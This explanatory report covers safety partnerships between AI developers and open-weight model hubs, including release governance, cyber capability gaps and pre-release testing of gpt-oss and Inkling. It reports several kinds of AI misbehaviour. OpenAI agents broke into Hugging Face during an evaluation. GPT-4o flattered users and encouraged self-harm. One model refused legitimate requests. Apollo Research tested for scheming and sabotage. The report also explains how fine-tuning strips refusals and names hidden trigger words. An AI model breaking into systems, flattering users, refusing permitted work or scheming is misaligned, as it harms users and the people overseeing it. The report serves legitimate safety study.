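# Safety partnerships between AI developers and open-weight model hubs: what they commit to and how they are governed

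## Open-weight models, model hubs and the kinds of safety partnership

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change because its developer has released its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. People usually get these models from a model hub, a public site that stores and distributes models from many developers. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. A safety partnership is a publicly announced arrangement in which a hub and at least one other organisation take on safety work or adopt safety rules for models. The other organisation may be a model's developer, a security company, a government institute or a university laboratory. There is no standard contract, and the partners have published few of their agreements, so outsiders know these arrangements mostly through announcements, site policies and the pages that accompany the models.

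### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Training gradually adjusts a model's numbers, billions of them in a large model, until the model gives useful answers. The finished numbers hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the files containing them and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses the term "open source" only for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, the families that most users have heard of, are open-weight only. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can therefore alter the finished model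 but usually cannot see what went into it, and the same is true of a hub that wants to check an upload.

A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, ban accounts or replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published. Users were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could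 not reach the copies.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model when they run it on their own machines. It therefore cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace a harmful act to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. If the developer finds a flaw and posts a corrected version, the correction helps only those who choose to install it.

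Users can also modify open-weight models. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out a filter that sits outside the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but further training (fine-tuning) can reverse this, often with little effort, and even fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken the refusals. The largest models are somewhat protected because retraining them takes a lot of hardware and skill. Tse and colleagues accept this but note that the protection is limited, because a single capable team can strip the safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download.

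These same properties are why many people want open weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: users can host a model privately without sending data to its provider, adapt it to their own tasks, and do some kinds of safety research, including AISI's, that need direct access to the weights. No provider can alter or withdraw the copy they hold, which a business that has built a product on the model may well count as an advantage.

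### How far open models trail closed ones

How much the loss of control matters depends on what the model can do. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with the gap of six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

The two ends of the July range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, in fields such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underrates open models.

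Later figures fall at the upper end of that range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3, an August 2026 model, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have since tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

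Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can mislead when ability comes in jumps. Closed models made a large jump in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat it. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview five months earlier because of the same ability. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, and their finding that an open model now has this kind of ability does not mean that it matches Mythos Preview's scores.

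The best open models are closer to closed ones in general ability. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla calculated about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can finish. The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so open models could be further behind the developers' best work.

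AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with the strongest closed systems can use them to find and fix weaknesses before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. The gap also affects how much care a release needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests judging open-weight models by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Tse and colleagues apply this idea by recommending the most intensive testing and outside audit for releases that outdo the closed frontier, and much lighter measures for those well below it.

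### What a hub does

A model hub stores model files and lists them in a searchable catalogue. The developer opens an account and uploads the weights, and the hub gives them a page and serves the downloads. The page includes a model card, in which the developer describes the model's training, uses, limits and test results. The developer can leave the files open to all or, on hubs that offer gated access, require users to identify themselves or accept terms before they download. Some hubs also run models for people who do not want to install them. Whoever operates such a service can filter requests and switch the model off, much as the developer of a closed model can, but only for people who use the model through that service.

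Model cards provide little safety information in practice because uploaders choose what to include. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, which found that uploaders disclosed the training datasets for 14%, gave information about bias for 18% and specified a licence for 32%.

Hugging Face hosts too many models for people to review each one closely by hand. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the September announcement that the chip maker had agreed to buy the company, lists more than 3 million models on the site, along with 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. More than 18 million people and more than 200,000 companies use it. Hugging Face also develops models, so it has to make its own release decisions. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) records that it trains the SmolLM models and maintains widely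 used software libraries.

Other hubs serve different users. ModelScope is Alibaba's hub in China. Kaggle, a Google site for data scientists, hosts models, datasets and competitions. GitHub mainly stores code, including many of the programs that use models. Civitai specialises in image models, and Ollama keeps a registry of compressed models that people can run on their own computers.

### Who controls what

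Between the training run and the person at the keyboard, control changes hands several times.

| Step | Who controls it | What that control includes | What lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Choice of data; training the model to refuse harmful requests | Later retraining by others |
| First release | Developer | Testing, timing, licence, choice of hub, or a decision not to publish | Every copy made after publication |
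| Hosting | Hub | Search, labels, access rules and removal on its own site | Copies on other hubs and on private machines |
| Modification | Anyone with a copy | Retraining, merging, compressing and re-uploading | What others do with the new version |
| Use | The end user, or a company that runs the model for users | Purpose, added filters, monitoring | Other people's copies |

The developer has almost complete control over a model until publication and very little afterwards. The hub has little say over how a model is made, but it can act at any time on the pages it hosts, including those for derivative models (modified, merged or compressed versions) that the original developer may not know about. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) divides responsibility in a similar way, holding developers responsible for creating a model and distribution platforms mainly responsible for how accessible it is.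 Tse and colleagues go further and describe distribution platforms, together with the companies that deploy models downstream, as the main means of control left after a release.

The strength of that lever depends on how easily models move between sites, which *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) measured for image models. It searched eight hubs, including Civitai, Hugging Face and ModelScope, and found 23,947 models whose own pages advertised a service that hub policies prohibit or restrict. About 41% had mirrors on another hub. About 12% had been banned by their original hub but could still be reached through CivArchive, a site that links to model files elsewhere and publishes no content policy. The counts treat separate versions and copies as separate models and cover only models that advertise their purpose openly, so they do not describe hubs as a whole. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a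 Labs, 2026) found that altered copies of language models also remain available under other accounts and in other registries after the original is gone.

This division gives developers and hubs a reason to work together. The developer knows its model, including whatever its tests revealed about dangerous abilities, while the hub can see what other people upload and take it down. But working together does not bring the copies back under control, because an agreement binds only those who made it, and other hubs may have no such agreement. Even on a participating hub, the developer's conditions can get lost. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model's use do not reliably survive when someone re-uploads a derivative.

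### Five kinds of partnership

The arrangements that people describe as safety partnerships differ a good deal in what the partners actually do. They fall into five kinds:

- Research on safety methods. The open-problems paper by Casper and colleagues is an example: its 22 authors include staff of Hugging Face, AISI and several universities.
- Shared safety tools, which one organisation publishes for others to use. Cisco, for instance, released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, as described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.
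- Scanning of files. In 2024 Hugging Face announced that the security company Protect AI would check model files on the hub for malicious code.
- Cooperation after an incident. The leading case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation and left a developer and a hub with the same breach to deal with.
- Industry alliances, such as the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026.

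Few of these are contracts between one developer and one hub. The research paper has authors from more than a dozen institutions but places no obligations on them. Cisco could release Antares without any promise from a hub. The scanning arrangement is between a hub and a security vendor and doesn't include the developers of the scanned models, while in an alliance many members share the commitments. Only the July incident involved a single developer and a single hub, and they were brought together by a break-in, with no sign of an earlier safety agreement.

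There is no known public record of a contract between a developer and a hub that sets out general safety duties for both. But like every other uploader, a developer accepts the hub's terms of service and content policy when it opens an account. This more ordinary legal tie is easy to overlook because nobody announces it as a partnership.

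## Agreeing on commitments

A hub's terms of service cover little beyond what a developer may upload and what the hub may do about it. If the two want to test models together, share safety tools or warn each other of attacks, they have to work out the terms themselves. They must decide what the work covers, what each partner will deliver, who pays, who may publish the results, who settles disputes, how long the arrangement lasts and how a partner can leave. On each point they can make a firm promise, which outsiders can check, or a loose one, which lets the partners change their plans but also lets them do nothing.

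Three arrangements show some of what partners have chosen so far. In late 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that judges whether content breaks a policy. ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source safety tools, set up a community around the model and ran an event with OpenAI and Hugging Face. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. In September 2026 news coverage described a partnership on methods for training and monitoring open models. Its members are Hugging Face, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models) and Base Labs (the research group of the AI hosting company Baseten).

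The commitments in the Base Labs partnership are the hardest to establish because there is no known public text of the agreement. Baseten published 18 blog posts that month, and none of them announced the partnership, according to Plushcap's *September 2026 Summaries* (2026). Base Labs' founding charter and research agenda are good evidence of what it has promised on its own account, but neither mentions Goodfire or the partnership, so they provide no evidence of what Hugging Face or Goodfire have committed to.

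### A shared tool: the classifier that reads a policy

Most content classifiers learn a rule from examples. A company pays people to label thousands of posts as acceptable or unacceptable, then trains a model to reproduce the labels. The company never gives the model the rule itself, so when it changes what it allows, it has to relabel the examples and train the model again.

Whoever deploys the gpt-oss-safeguard classifier writes a policy in ordinary language that specifies what counts as a violation, what does not, how to treat borderline cases and which labels to return. The deployer's software sends the model this policy and the item to judge. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and ends with a label, and the software acts on the label, for instance by blocking the item or passing it to a human reviewer. When the model gets a case wrong, the deployer can read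 the reasoning, find the clause that caused the error, reword it and run the same cases again without retraining the model.

Suppose a hub wanted to screen the descriptions of uploaded models. Its policy might allow models that detect fraudulent messages and prohibit models that write them. A page offering "bank notices that get past spam filters" never mentions fraud, but a classifier that reasons about the policy could still infer that the model is meant for it. If the uploader described the same model as a business writing assistant, the page would probably pass, because the classifier reads only the text and cannot examine the model's weights. The classifier's stated reasons also may not match what produced its answer.

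Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* welcomes the ability of users to inspect the reasoning of OpenAI's classifier and revise the policies it applies, but notes that the policies and examples behind OpenAI's own safety systems remain private. Deployers therefore have to supply their own policy. They also have to test the classifier in each language their users speak, pay for the computing, hear appeals and decide what action a label should trigger.

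That last decision is harder than it looks when violations are rare. In a hypothetical example, one item in 1,000 breaks the policy, and the classifier catches 95% of violations while wrongly flagging 2% of harmless items. Out of 100,000 items, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 1,998, so fewer than one flag in twenty is right. A deployer with enough reviewers can check the flagged items, but one that deletes them automatically will mostly delete harmless material. Two deployers could therefore run the same model with the same policy and treat their users very differently.

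To make this work less isolating, ROOST launched the ROOST Model Community in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. The community is a GitHub-based group, open to anyone, for researchers and practitioners who use open models to protect online spaces. ROOST also announced a hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face in San Francisco on December 8, 2025. Anyone could check whether the hackathon took place on that date, but there is no similar test for the community, which could go quiet for a year without anyone breaking a promise.

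### An alliance with many members and few terms

The Open Secure AI Alliance is much larger. Nvidia announced it on July 27, 2026, citing that month's break-in at Hugging Face as a reason defenders need open tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reported that nearly 40 companies had joined at launch, but that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had not. Eight days later, Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* put the membership at more than 120.

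The partner list in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* has since grown to 122 names. It includes Hugging Face, GitHub and several developers of open models, including Mistral and Nvidia itself. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI are missing. They make the Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models, which are among the most capable that a hub like Hugging Face distributes. These developers can use any tools the alliance publishes, but they have made no commitments to it.

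The members' commitments are fairly general, and Nvidia sets no minimum contribution. Members have promised to use open technologies to fix and disclose vulnerabilities, and to develop and share tools that protect software and AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) similarly describes the foundation's reason for joining as encouraging open tools for securing AI systems.

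The specific contributions are easier to assess, but many were already finished when they were contributed. Hugging Face contributed Safetensors, a format for storing weights that prevents files from running code on the user's machine, which it had already offered to the PyTorch Foundation. Nvidia contributed NOOA, a research framework that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and trace. Finished tools are more useful to defenders than plans, but listing them doesn't commit anyone to further work. SpaceXAI's plan to publish the weights of its Grok models is one of the few entries about the future. It is a promise about openness, and counts as a promise about safety only if one accepts the alliance's argument that the two go together.

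Some of the tools that members added in August are directly relevant to open-weight models. Nvidia lists Shieldstral, a safety classifier that Mistral published as open weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the coding company Cognition's evaluation of security and alignment risks in models derived from open ones. Cognition found that further training can reduce those risks. Nvidia's own entry, Garak, lets a security team check a model for data leaks and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) before release. A hub could run any of these tools on the models it hosts, but nothing in the alliance's announcements requires it to.

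Those announcements also do not name a governing body, a budget, a term or a way to leave. The nearest thing to a common rule is the draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), under which organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence so that others can learn from them. An alliance working group is writing it, with contributors including Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat, and the Linux Foundation published it for comment on August 4. Nvidia does not explain who would adopt the proposed guidelines or what would happen to a member that ignored them.

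Nvidia also asks policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions on them. A company that joins the alliance lends its name to that position as well as to the tools.

### Scope and deliverables

A firm scope lists the models, the risks and the stage of work that the partners will cover. Its main advantage is that everyone can see what is left out. If a developer and a hub agree only to "work on safety", the developer may assume that the hub checks derivative models, while the hub assumes that the developer tested for them before release. With a written list, one of them would have noticed that neither had taken responsibility for derivative models.

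A list of models goes out of date quickly. In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, began moving users of its V4-Flash service to it and planned the same for V4-Pro, according to Plushcap. A partnership that had listed only V4-Flash and V4-Pro in August would soon have been monitoring only old versions.

A rule for choosing models stays current longer than a fixed list. For a survey of safety reporting, Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of October 15, 2025, that had released a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that year, and picked the most downloaded model from each. A hub and its partners could apply the same rule every quarter to keep their list current, though it would miss a dangerous model with few downloads.

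The survey is also a useful menu of deliverables. Its authors searched each developer's technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safety work:

- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- training that makes the model's safeguards harder to remove
- tests of how the model holds up when someone tampers with it
- staged release
- ways of tracing where a model came from

For FLUX, an image model from Black Forest Labs, they found one to three sentences on data filtering and no mention of the other four. A partner that promised to publish even a page on each would add to the public record.

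Researchers can fairly object to committing to a result, because they don't know in advance what will work. A group that commits to delivering a reliable monitor by June may find in May that the idea was wrong. It will then be tempted to release a poor monitor, or to promise only nearly finished work next time. The partners can avoid this by promising instead to publish a report, by a given date, on how often the monitor was right and wrong on named models, whatever the results.

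Scope and deliverables also depend on each other. For example, in September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had predicted changes in a language model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in ability. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes the materials for its post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds. Few other developers do, so the method would not carry over directly to Kimi or GLM. A promise to bring such methods to "open models" might therefore cover thousands of models or only a handful, and the partners should specify which models they mean.

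### Who pays and who may publish

A published budget protects safety work from being the first thing a company drops when it gets busy, and shows readers who might be influencing the results. Partners have reasons not to publish one, since companies rarely disclose what they spend on research, and a small non-profit cannot match a chip maker's cash, though it may bring more expertise. Contributions in kind, such as staff time, computing or finished tools, suit unequal partners better, but they are harder to count and easier to withdraw quietly.

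Base Labs' *Careers* offers research fellows 12 weeks' pay at an annual rate of $225,000, or about $52,000 each, plus a dedicated computing budget. One fellowship track is called "Alignment as a craft". Base Labs chooses research problems that matter both to open science and to where Baseten is headed, which is reasonable for a company and relevant when reading the results. Although the fellows' pay is public, the cost of the partnership with Hugging Face and Goodfire is not, nor is how the three divide it.

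Baseten and Hugging Face also do business together. Hugging Face's site lets users run models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 through Baseten. Base Labs' *Our research agenda* says that many organisations hesitate to use open models because they do not trust them. Both companies would gain if a good safety tool overcame that hesitation, so they have an incentive to build one. They have much less incentive to publish evidence that a popular model is unsafe, so the right to publish matters for such findings.

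The firm version of the right to publish lets any partner release its findings without the others' approval, perhaps after a fixed delay to fix any problems they reveal. The argument for a looser version is that some findings help attackers, such as a paper that shows how to strip a model's safeguards. A delay gives the maker of closed software time to repair it for everyone, but it achieves less with open weights because the developer cannot repair the copies people already hold, and users who hear nothing will keep relying on them. This favours a short delay and early warning to the companies that run the model for others, though partners might reasonably withhold all details of a method that makes biological or cyber attacks much easier.

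Base Labs has described its publication policy in three ways. The first of four commitments in its charter, *A note from the lab*, is to "publish without exception", including negative results. The second, to make results, methods and data public "whenever possible", is a little weaker. The careers page describes every fellow's result as "meant to go out in the open". A Goodfire researcher who found something embarrassing about a Baseten product could not tell from these statements which version applied, or whether any of them covered joint work.

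Under the SAFE draft, organisations would report incidents confidentially to the exchange, which would tell those affected and publish recommendations based on the recurring failures it found. People are more likely to report their mistakes this way, but outsiders have to trust whoever turns the private reports into public advice.

### Disputes, duration and exit

Partners in a safety project can disagree about basic things, such as whether a test result counts as a vulnerability or whether a derivative model is dangerous enough to take down. A firm agreement names someone to decide, such as a committee, an outside expert or one of the partners, while a loose one relies on goodwill. Relying on goodwill is quicker and cheaper, and is probably enough for three research groups writing a paper, but it works less well among more than 120 companies, many of them competitors. If an agreement doesn't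 cover disputes, the hub still decides what appears on its own pages and the developer decides what it releases.

An end date prompts everyone to ask whether the work was worth doing, but it can also cut off maintenance just as people have come to depend on a tool. If OpenAI stopped supporting gpt-oss-safeguard, deployers could still use and adapt their copies. This permanence is an advantage in a safety tool, though it makes dangerous open models hard to deal with. A monitoring service or shared incident-reporting line, however, ends when the partner running it withdraws, so it needs a notice period and a handover plan.

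Outsiders also need to know when a partner leaves. The alliance's page calls all 122 organisations "inaugural partners", including Amazon, which Nvidia introduced on August 4 as one of the newest members. The list gives no joining dates. If a company left and Nvidia removed its name, a reader without an old copy of the list couldn't tell.

The table compares the three arrangements. "Not stated" means no public term is known; the partners may have settled the point privately.

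| Choice | gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, ROOST, Hugging Face) | Open Secure AI Alliance | Base Labs, Hugging Face and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Open tools for judging content against a policy | Open tools for securing software and AI agents | Methods for training and monitoring open models |
| Named deliverables | The model's weights; the ROOST Model Community; a hackathon on December 8, 2025 | Members' own tools; draft SAFE guidelines | Not stated; Base Labs alone plans a "safety stack", with no date |
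| Who pays | Not stated | Not stated; members contribute tools | Not stated; Base Labs pays its own fellows |
| Who may publish | Not stated | Not stated in general; SAFE would publish advice drawn from confidential reports | Not stated; Base Labs promises to publish its own results |
| Who decides disputes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
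| Exit | Not stated; users keep the weights they have downloaded | Not stated | Not stated |

The partners have said the most about what they hope to make and the least about what happens if things go wrong. That is normal for an announcement, but it is a poor basis for relying on the partnership.

The table has no row for the hub's own duties because none of the three arrangements sets them out. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, started from the question of what those duties should be in 2024. Its guidance *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop with GitHub, spreads responsibility across the organisations that train, adapt, host and build on open models. The guidance is voluntary and now rather old, but it gives hubs safety duties specific to hosting. In the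 newer arrangements, Hugging Face is an event partner, a contributor of a file format and a research collaborator, and none of these roles requires it to change how it handles uploads.

### The Base Labs partnership after a year

By September 2027 the partnership will be a year old. A paper, dataset or tool naming all three partners would be direct evidence of joint work, and the simplest to look for. Hugging Face might also have started using a monitoring method on its own site, which would be easy to notice.

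Base Labs' plans for its own work include more that can be checked. In its research agenda, it promises a safety stack for open models, to deal with problems such as censorship and trigger words (phrases that set off hidden behaviour) and to train models towards a written set of values. In a year's time, it will be clear whether people can download this. Base Labs also promises a public collection of training environments (simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error) and a hub to store them. The next group of fellows starts in May 2027 and finishes in the summer, so some results from the alignment track could be out by the anniversary.

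The publication list of Base Labs (2026) provides a baseline. On December 3, 2026, it showed six items, all from October and November. Two introduce what the group calls decision models, and the other four concern techniques for training and running models. Judging by the titles, none is about safety or monitoring. Two or three months is too short a period to draw much from this, and the group has some background in the area. In March 2026, Baseten published its study of different ways to train a model on a written set of principles. But the partnership's reported subject, "methods for training and monitoring open models", is so broad that several of these papers would already count towards it. The partners could publish a respectable amount on training over a year, do nothing on monitoring, and still have done what they set out to do.

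Other promises could never be shown to have failed:

- The promise to publish without exception. Readers can see whether any negative results appear, but not whether all of them do, because an unpublished result leaves no trace outside the lab.
- The promise to share data whenever possible. Base Labs decides what is possible.
- The safety stack, for as long as it has no date. If it does not exist in September 2027, it may simply be late.
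- The aim of moving models towards values "more aligned with American open-source". Nobody has said what those values are or how to measure them.
- The charter's promise to set goalposts and not move them. This one would be easy to check if Base Labs published the goalposts before each project began, and is impossible to check if it does not.

Small changes of wording would fix most of these. For example, the partners could commit to releasing a detector for trigger words under an open licence by September 30, 2027, and to publishing its error rates on five named models even if the detector turned out to be useless. They would still be free to choose the method.

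### A checklist for reading an agreement

Most readers will meet these partnerships as a blog post or a news story. A few questions help in working out how much has been promised:

- Is there an agreement to read, or only an announcement? An announcement shows what its publisher intends. If the other partners have posted nothing, or have described the work differently, they may not see themselves as bound.
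- Who has to act? "Members are building" tools puts no particular member under an obligation. "Hugging Face will scan every upload" would.
- Which of the listed items already existed? Cross those out and see what is left.
- Does each remaining promise have a date, and a number or product that would settle whether the partner kept it?
- Where are the softening words? "Whenever possible", "meant to" and "plans to" each leave a way out, and sometimes for good reason.
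- What happens when the partners' interests diverge, for example when one of them finds a serious flaw in another's model the week before a launch?
- Would anyone outside know if a partner stopped taking part? It is worth saving a dated copy of the page on the day of the announcement.

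## Testing a model before its weights are published

A developer can act on a bad test result only while it still holds the only copies of the model, so it has to run its most important safety tests before it uploads the weights to a hub. There is no standard procedure for this. Two of the fullest public accounts come from OpenAI, which released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that released its Inkling model in July 2026. Together with the framework by Tse and colleagues, they suggest this order of work:

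1. Choose the harms. The usual candidates are help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a less obvious one: attackers may study an open model to find flaws in similar closed models.
2. Test the model as it is, with the tools that users are likely to give it, such as a web browser.
3. Test it again after worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model towards the chosen harms to estimate what a misuser could get from it.
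4. Compare the results with those of models that are already public, to estimate the marginal risk.
5. Have outsiders repeat part of the work, with full access to the weights.
6. Decide whether to release. Tse and colleagues would set the limit lower for an open model than for a closed one, to allow for the developer's loss of control.
7. Publish the results, and repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, the model's tools or the form of release changes.

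### Why a test of refusals says little

Developers of open models have often estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this rate describes only the released version. A determined attacker will use a modified one. The team made such a version by training gpt-oss with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

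One of their biology tests shows how refusals can make a model seem to know less than it does. Gryphon Free Response requires detailed answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. Human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, but after worst-case fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts.

Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals, and that an attacker can get the original model to write those examples. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. As larger models become more dangerous without safeguards, refusal tests may therefore become less informative about that danger.

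A model's refusal score also depends on the test. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives results for nine open and closed models on two refusal tests. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, all nine score between 98.0% and 99.8%. Scores vary much more on FORTRESS, which uses prompts designed to get around safeguards. Inkling scores 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%, although both score 98.6% on StrongREJECT. Claude Fable 5 scores 96.0% on the FORTRESS prompts but only 55.1% on a matching set of harmless ones, compared with Inkling's 95.9%, so it seems to achieve some of its caution by refusing legitimate requests.

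These figures are useful to a company that runs an unmodified model for the public. They also help in assessing the risk from users who would misuse a model if it were easy but would not retrain one. For more capable attackers, the developer needs to know what the model can do once its refusals have been removed.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues considered a skilled team of attackers with a computing budget of a million dollars or more, able to collect specialist data but not to build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate what this team might do, they trained one near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for hacking. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. They did not test for a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because the model was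 nowhere near the level of concern.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist datasets. Early experiments showed that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They compared the trained model with human experts and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

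| Biology test | Task | Expert score | gpt-oss after worst-case fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Explain the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; about level with the open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that need unwritten expert knowledge | 80% | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
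| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose failures in procedures that are not online | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Below the experts; clearly above the open models |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on three of the four tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped to run four more tests. On these, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

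Hacking was harder to teach, though the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. On a separate set of professional-level exercises, the gain was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising ideas.

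The study concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available but did not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI released the model partly on that basis. The researchers used a fairly small training dataset and basic tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. But they did not give the rival open models the same fine-tuning, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

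METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not repeat the experiments (METR, 2025). OpenAI gave it a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR counted eight in its own table and considers one more partly addressed.

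Some of the recommendations changed the tests. METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI used at the time. METR asked for extra checks, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version after finding that the original had inflated their scores.

OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to explain what result would have counted as High. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss scored but not whether any plausible score would have stopped the release.

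METR also noted that its review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. The upload would look like any other to a hub, and this could happen without anyone intending harm.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights on Hugging Face on July 15, 2026, and explained its testing two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Because Inkling was not among the most capable models, the company mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make an existing danger easier to exploit. This is a useful addition because the gpt-oss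 study distinguished between models only by their test scores.

Thinking Machines ran three sets of its own tests on Inkling. The first covered weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking, and measured both Inkling's knowledge and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered general misuse, including cases where the model acts as an agent with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in text, images and audio across 17 languages. In all three, the company found that Inkling's results were similar to those of other open models.

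Four outside organisations had access to the model before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

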